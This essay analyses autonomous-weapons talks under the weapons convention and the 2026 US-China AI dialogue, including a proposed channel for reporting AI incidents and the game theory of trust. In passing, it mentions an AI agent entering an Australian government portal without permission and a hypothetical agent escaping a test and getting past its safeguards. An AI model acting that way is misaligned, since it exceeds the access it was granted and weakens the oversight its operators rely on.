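For more than a decade, governments have discussed weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Decisions require consensus, so one country can block them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted binding rules by the end of 2026, and the convention's review conference in Geneva that November was the last realistic opportunity to start negotiating them.

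The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of binding rules and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The United States proposed spending five years drafting non-binding guidelines instead. Russia held up the first day by insisting that observers speak only at the end of the session, which no other country supported (IBTimes UK, *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*).

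Diplomats quoted in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian account based on reporting by *The Guardian*, said that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for a compromise. China was open to a new protocol. Some opponents of binding rules argued that the existing laws of war were enough. Antena 3 lists France and Germany among the opponents, but IBTimes UK lists them among the supporters.

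The conference ended early on 21 November with a mandate for experts to work on an international instrument for two years and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

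Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the countries that object, as others did with cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. Leaving out the major military powers would be a more serious problem with autonomous weapons, because they are the most likely to build the best ones and sell them to others.

### Whether small agreements lead anywhere

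Critics call such commitments cheap talk, game theorists' term for messages that senders can send without giving anything up. In the assurance game, a state that plans to race does better if its rival holds back, so it has a strong incentive to promise restraint itself. Two captains on a collision course have no such incentive to lie about which way they are turning. This is why the Incidents at Sea Agreement could work without inspectors, while a promise to keep AI out of a command system is much harder to rely on.

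A state's promise is some evidence that it is trustworthy if an untrustworthy state might refuse to make the same promise. Suppose a government thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its rival is trustworthy, and needs to be 67% confident before it will accept a larger agreement. Suppose also that every trustworthy state would sign a smaller agreement.

| Untrustworthy states that would also sign | Chance that a state that signs is trustworthy |
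|---|---|
| All | 33% |
| Half | 50% |
| A quarter | 67% |

China's refusals in 2023 and 2024 show that it does not sign everything it is asked to, so its agreement in Lima was some evidence of its views. But no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war without permission. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that neither side's restraint depended on the other's, and that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. A rival that sees China or the United States keep such a promise learns very little about whether that country would keep an inconvenient one, such as the 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets.

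Some critics also think small agreements do harm, because governments can use them as an excuse to do nothing more. Stop Killer Robots makes this complaint about the Geneva mandate, since armies will keep deploying autonomous weapons during two more years of talks. The Limited Test Ban Treaty supports this worry, because it ended most of the fallout but not the arms race. But a small agreement can delay a larger one only if the larger one was possible, and in Geneva, Russia and the United States would have refused a binding treaty.

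MacCarthy and Schonander argue almost the opposite. They want American and Chinese experts to exchange safety methods regularly without bargaining, and think limits might become possible later, once the two sides trust each other a little more. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says the unofficial dialogue has survived because of mutual interest rather than mutual trust, which suggests that a channel can be useful long before either side trusts the other.

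The historical record only modestly supports the hope that stricter agreements will follow. The hotline came nine years before SALT I, but satellites and the Soviet Union's catching up in missiles did more to make SALT I possible. The Incidents at Sea Agreement can hardly have led to SALT I, which was signed a day later. The 1991 withdrawals never led to a treaty on tactical weapons. All three were still worthwhile because they made accidental war less likely or removed dangerous weapons.

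The Lima statement has done less than the naval agreement. Sullivan hoped it would be a foundation for further work, but Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, observed in September 2026 that the two governments had held no official dialogue on AI since May 2024. The naval agreement made meetings a habit because officers had to meet every year and answer complaints about particular ships, while the Lima statement gave nobody a reason to meet again. Washington and Beijing could change that without revealing any software if the officers responsible for nuclear command met once a year to discuss what they mean by human control and which uses of AI in early warning worry them most.

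## What politics in Washington and Beijing allow in late 2026

After their Geneva meeting in May 2024, the American and Chinese governments held no official talks on AI for more than two years. The November 2024 Lima statement on nuclear decisions did not commit either side to meet again. Trump then returned to office, and the two countries spent much of 2025 in a trade war. In 2026 he and Xi Jinping met in May, September and November. They agreed to start a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel to warn each other about incidents, but they have published almost no rules for either.

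### How the talks resumed

In the spring of 2026 American AI models became much better at hacking, notably Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Officials find it easier to fear a model that breaks into computer networks than a hypothetical superintelligence, and criminals could use such a model against either country. AI was on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The timing suggests that the new models helped restart the talks, though both leaders also wanted to keep the trade war from resuming.

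Accounts differ on how much attention AI received at the Beijing summit. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) called it a major focus. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* listed it among the subjects the leaders discussed only lightly. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

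By July the two governments were planning talks for September, which *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) described as the first on AI under Trump. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal did not include chip export controls and that Beijing did not say at first whether it would accept. Beijing accepted within a week, during Xi's visit to Washington.

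| Date | Meeting or speech | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | No second meeting |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump visits Beijing | A promise of talks between the governments |
| 20 September | Bessent meets Chinese officials | An American proposal for incident alerts |
| 23–25 September | Xi visits Washington | Agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel |
| 10 November | Bessent speaks in New York | A plan to exchange testing methods |
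| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | A promise of closer cooperation, and an understanding on military AI |

China's acceptance of a dialogue and an incident channel in September was a small but real change. In Geneva its delegation had asked for chips in return for cooperation, but Beijing accepted without getting any. It may have only postponed the demand, but it no longer insisted on settling export controls first.

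### What the two governments agreed

Each government published its own account of the September agreement. The American account is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. The Chinese account is a list of results in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both accounts include the same three points about AI: the two countries will hold a dialogue to exchange views on its risks and benefits, hold the next exchange by or in November, and establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

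The main difference is over the name. The White House reported that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" and called the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Xinhua called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and did not use the new term. According to Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* (2026), the White House wanted the term for "applicable" technologies, which suggests that it might not cover every AI system. If a simple program wrongly shut down a power station, Beijing could call it an AI incident while Washington said that no super intelligence was involved. The two sides could settle this by listing the kinds of system they mean, even if each uses a different name for the list.

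The Chinese text also mentions a separate promise by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum may matter as much for AI accidents as the civilian channel, because officers would probably respond first to an intrusion that looked like an attack.

Bessent described the dialogue in more detail in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in prepared remarks that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. He said the purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also warned Americans to have no illusions about their differences with China. The speech described what Washington hoped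 to discuss and did not bind China to anything.

Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the whole relationship, and that the United States had not yet published its own account. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Trump said he and Xi thought guardrails for AI were a good thing, but did not say what the guardrails would be.

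Published accounts do not make clear whether the November exchange promised in September was a working meeting of specialists or only part of the leaders' conversation. The presidents had an hour, with trade, Iran and Taiwan also on the agenda, which left little time to compare methods of testing models.

### The missing rules for the incident channel

Neither of the September texts defines an incident. Analysts interviewed by VOA before the Shenzhen meeting suggested how the two governments might fill the gaps.

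| Question | September texts | What analysts suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents require a notice? | Not stated | An AI agent breaking into computer systems, or serious physical or economic harm |
| Who receives it? | Not stated | Technical staff, and the two leaders in the gravest cases |
| What must the sender disclose? | Not stated | Enough to be useful, with protection for sensitive information |
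| Does anyone verify the notices? | No provision | No specific proposal |
| Does the agreement limit any AI system? | No | None expected |

Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government portal would meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's. With a low threshold, there would be more warnings, and both sides would learn more about near misses. But companies and governments would also be required to admit more embarrassing failures to a rival, so they would be more tempted to keep quiet.

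Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has good reason to report an accident, and would also want help if criminals carried out an attack, but it is very unlikely to announce an attack of its own. Sisson thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should quickly reach both leaders.

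Triolo points out that each government would first need a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents, because Washington cannot warn Beijing about an accident that an American company has concealed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. Before hearing from Washington, Chinese officials see a 30% chance that the attack was deliberate. They assume that Washington would describe 30% of deliberate attacks as accidents.

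| Share of real accidents that Washington reports | Chance of an attack after a notice | Chance of an attack if no notice comes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 38% |
| 90% | 13% | 75% |

If Washington usually reports accidents, its notices will be more reassuring, but Chinese officials will be much more alarmed by an intrusion it doesn't report. They will suspect that the intrusion was deliberate, and they will be wrong whenever a company has hidden its mistake from the government. The channel would therefore be safer if the country that suffered an intrusion could also use it to ask questions, instead of waiting for a notice.

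The officials on each end would also need to know one another, or at least whom to call. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. China has failed to answer American calls in past crises, and nothing published since September obliges either side to answer.

### What brings the two sides together

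The leaders' personal relationship is one reason the talks have survived. Xi met Trump at Shenzhen airport on 18 November, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump had met Xi when Xi arrived near Washington in September. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as both were in charge.

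Such warmth can get officials to meet, and may stop one of them from cancelling a meeting over a minor dispute. It is a poor foundation for a lasting agreement, because Trump has only two years left in office. The Chinese scholar Wu Xinbo, quoted by Global Times, was somewhat reassured by the Shenzhen meeting. He thought Trump's attitude showed that the Republican losses in the midterm elections had not changed his basic approach to China. Wu wanted working teams to put the leaders' understandings into practice, which would also make the dialogue less dependent on two men.

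Both governments fear accidents, and both have reason to fear what criminals and terrorists might do with AI. Either could benefit from a warning that a dangerous program was spreading without having to trust the other. Exchanging such warnings is closer to the earlier example of two captains trying to avoid a collision than to an arms treaty. Each government has little incentive to send a false warning, though it might still blame criminals for something its own agents had done.

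Some American AI companies have also called for the industry to slow down. They have a strong interest in whether their Chinese competitors slow down too, since they would otherwise lose customers and perhaps their technical lead. Their support may help a president present cooperation with China as something American industry wants, though opponents can answer that companies favour rules that suit themselves. The calls have not persuaded Trump so far. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reported in September that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

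### What pulls them apart

Trump has agreed to talk about AI risks but is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership. Before Xi's September visit, he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He added that this was China's position too. Xi, however, said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control. Trump's government will discuss risks with Beijing directly but does not want an international body to set limits. In 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on military AI for fear of a "global governance regime".

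A serious argument supports this position. If the greatest danger is that China will get the most powerful AI first, any rule that slows American companies could increase it. Bessent said in June that China getting ahead was the "biggest risk" America faced on AI, as Seth (2026) reports in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. By November he was promising to exchange testing methods with Beijing. The two statements are consistent if sharing testing methods does little to help China catch up, but they rule out most limits on development.

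Trump's officials disagree about how hard to press China. Bessent said in November that he was frustrated by how slowly Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department was restricting sales of some Nvidia chips, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, citing the Associated Press. Trump put off tougher limits. Asked about these divisions just before his trip, he said that you don't want to insult China "just before you get there". Bessent is also the official most closely associated with the AI dialogue, and his support for faster chip restrictions may help him defend the talks at home, since few people can accuse him of being soft. From Beijing's point of view, however, his department is offering cooperation on safety while helping to write the chip restrictions.

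The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted by The Straits Times, thinks Chinese officials blame these divisions for the latest restrictions and have concluded that Trump himself is their best option. If she is right, Beijing has a reason to keep the dialogue going even when it dislikes American policy, because the alternative may be worse. But it also has a reason to deal with the president's circle and avoid the agencies that would have to run an incident channel every day.

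Suspicion of theft and spying makes ordinary technical exchanges harder to defend. American companies complain that Chinese developers copy their models by training on the models' answers. Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property protection to be one of the two main AI subjects at the September summit, but it does not appear in Xinhua's list of results. In November, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia after The New York Times reported that he had an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security had been compromised. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless, and Trump played them down.

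None of this shows that an incident report would help a spy, but a senator who has just read about the Nvidia affair may ask why American officials are explaining software failures to Beijing. Triolo expects the channel to remain useful when relations are tense only if both sides can protect sensitive information, so they would have to agree on what a notice may leave out.

China's commerce ministry has also threatened countermeasures if Washington presses ahead with the November rule on overseas data centres. Beijing had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to end later that month. The wider trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027. A new Congress meets at about the same time, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to push for stricter chip controls. If the trade war resumed, the AI talks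 could be among the first contacts to end, even though an incident channel would be most useful when relations are tense.

### How Chinese officials and scholars see the talks

Xi's public statements on AI have been consistent and general. At the White House in September, he said that competition between the two countries should be a race in which each tries to catch up with the other, not a wrestling match with one winner, according to News India Times' *China and US must hold line of no conflict, no confrontation* (2026). He also wanted the two armed forces to improve their crisis communication. In Shenzhen, he called for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks, according to Xinhua's summary. He has not said publicly which limits, if any, China would accept on its own models.

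The Chinese government also cares about status. After the May summit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described the new relationship as based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September both governments' texts had added "respect". The word reflects a Chinese demand that bears on AI, though an American negotiator might think it trivial. Beijing does not want to be the junior party whose models Washington examines, so it would more readily accept tests and risk categories that specialists from both countries had written together than an American standard.

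After the May summit, Fudan University's centre on AI governance thought that the meeting had given AI a more pragmatic place in the US-China relationship and that the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising (Fudan University, 2026). Before the summit, the centre had asked whether the two sides could get past a procedural success and start practical work on risks. Six months after the summit, the two governments still had not published a procedure for reporting risks.

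Other Chinese commentators doubted American motives. Asia Times reported before the September summit that state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. They pointed to AI partnerships that China had formed with 28 countries in July. They also expected the United States to tighten its technology controls whatever the talks produced, and thought this would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

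Their prediction about the controls came true within two months. Their account of American motives is weaker, because a government can fear both an accident and a competitor. If Chinese leaders had believed that Washington was negotiating from weakness, they would probably have demanded more than an exchange of views. Still, an official who suspects that the talks are an attempt to slow China down will read every American question about a Chinese model as part of that attempt.

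Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year, but he did not expect summits to change America's decision to compete with China. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization wanted the United States to deal with what he called the negative factors it had introduced, meaning the new chip measures. Both men were speaking to the press, and experts in China rarely contradict the leadership, so their caution is more interesting given how warm the official line was that week.

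### The three-power declaration of 19 November

On the day Trump met Xi, the two also joined Putin for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Trump had been asking for three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons, and had raised the idea with Xi in September. The three leaders' joint declaration did not mention such talks. According to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, without saying when it would begin.

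The declaration limits no weapons and provides for no inspections. Putin said it had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said officials from the three countries would stay in contact, which is the closest thing to a practical next step. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* reported that day that China and Russia had published the text but the White House had not.

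Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in 1985. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated it in January 2022, the month before Russia invaded Ukraine. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) dismisses the new declaration as flattery for three leaders who do not want to answer to anyone, and notes that it names none of the wars now under way. Most of the rest of the declaration concerns fuel supplies, UN reform and officials' immunity from international courts.

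That judgement is fair to the text but may be too harsh on the meeting. In 1985 the same sentence came at the start of a process that produced the INF Treaty two years later. But Gorbachev was willing to accept inspections and give up more missiles than the United States did. None of the three leaders in Shenzhen offered anything comparable in writing. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the reaffirmation positive and asked for action to follow it.

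AI is not among the declaration's main subjects, and Russia is not part of the AI dialogue. Its absence seems sensible for now, because the United States and China develop nearly all the leading models, and a third government with a veto would make it harder to agree on even a reporting form.

### The five concessions in turn

The agreements of 2026 ask little of the United States.

| Concession | What Washington is giving | What it is holding back |
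|---|---|---|
| A lead | Nothing | Limits on chips, training or models |
| Secrecy | News of some incidents, testing methods | Inspections, access to data centres |
| The first move | It proposed the alert system | Restraint before China shows any |
| Technology | Perhaps some tools for testing models | Its most advanced chips |
| Political capital | The president's time and reputation | A treaty or law that Congress would have to approve |

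Washington refuses to give up any of its lead, and no senior official has suggested otherwise. VOA reports that Trump does not want to share America's technological lead with China. A leader who expects his country to stay ahead has little reason to accept equality, as the earlier example of a lead worth 20 showed, and even less if he also doubts that the danger is serious. Trump seems to hold both views. An accident could convince him that the danger is serious without changing his expectation that America will stay ahead.

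Washington has agreed in principle to reveal some of its failures. How much it reveals will depend on the threshold for reporting and on what a notice must contain. A report that an agent escaped from a test, with the time and the systems it reached, would reveal much less than an explanation of how it got past its safeguards. Sharing testing methods would reveal an amount somewhere in between, since the questions and answers from a test of hacking skill could help someone train an AI to hack better.

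The United States moved first by proposing the alert system before China had said it would accept. This was easy, because a refusal would only have embarrassed Bessent a little. Washington could go further by sending notices for a few months whether or not Beijing did the same, much as Osgood advised. It would lose little if it stopped after several unanswered notices. Opponents would object, correctly, that China would learn about American failures without giving anything in return, though newspapers have already reported many of the incidents so far.

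Washington has kept chips out of the talks, which probably helped the two governments agree on a channel quickly. But this also leaves Washington with nothing prepared to offer if it ever wants China to accept a limit.

Trump is taking some political risk, though more through his friendship with Xi and Putin than through AI. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, called the three-way summit a "historic embarrassment" and a betrayal. The AI dialogue has attracted less anger, probably because it involves so few concessions. It would attract more if Trump asked Congress for a law requiring companies to report incidents, which Triolo thinks the channel needs. But the law would also be useful at home, so he could defend it without mentioning China.

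### What analysts think is attainable

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. He still sees dialogue as a useful confidence-building measure that helps each government understand the risks. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November either, but she thought even a modest agreement could become a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University wants to begin with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

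These views differ more about what comes after 2026 than about 2026 itself. McGuire argues that China will not accept second place while it believes it can catch up, that the United States will not accept equality while it is ahead, and that more talks will not change this. Sisson's hope depends on officials learning something from each other that changes what they want, or at least building a channel that works well enough for their successors to keep it.

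McGuire seems right about limits on AI development, which neither government has proposed and which would not win political support in the United States at present. He may be too pessimistic about the incident channel. The governments have agreed to create it but have done little of what the agreement allows. They could each name an office, choose a threshold together, exchange test messages and write a one-page form without giving up any chips or admitting inspectors. Trump could approve all of this without the Senate, and Xi has already endorsed the general idea.

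Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. On AI, a named contact and an agreed definition of an incident would be a better result than another promise of closer cooperation. Both are routine enough for officials to settle without the two presidents, provided that the trade truce holds and someone in each capital is authorized to talk to the other side.
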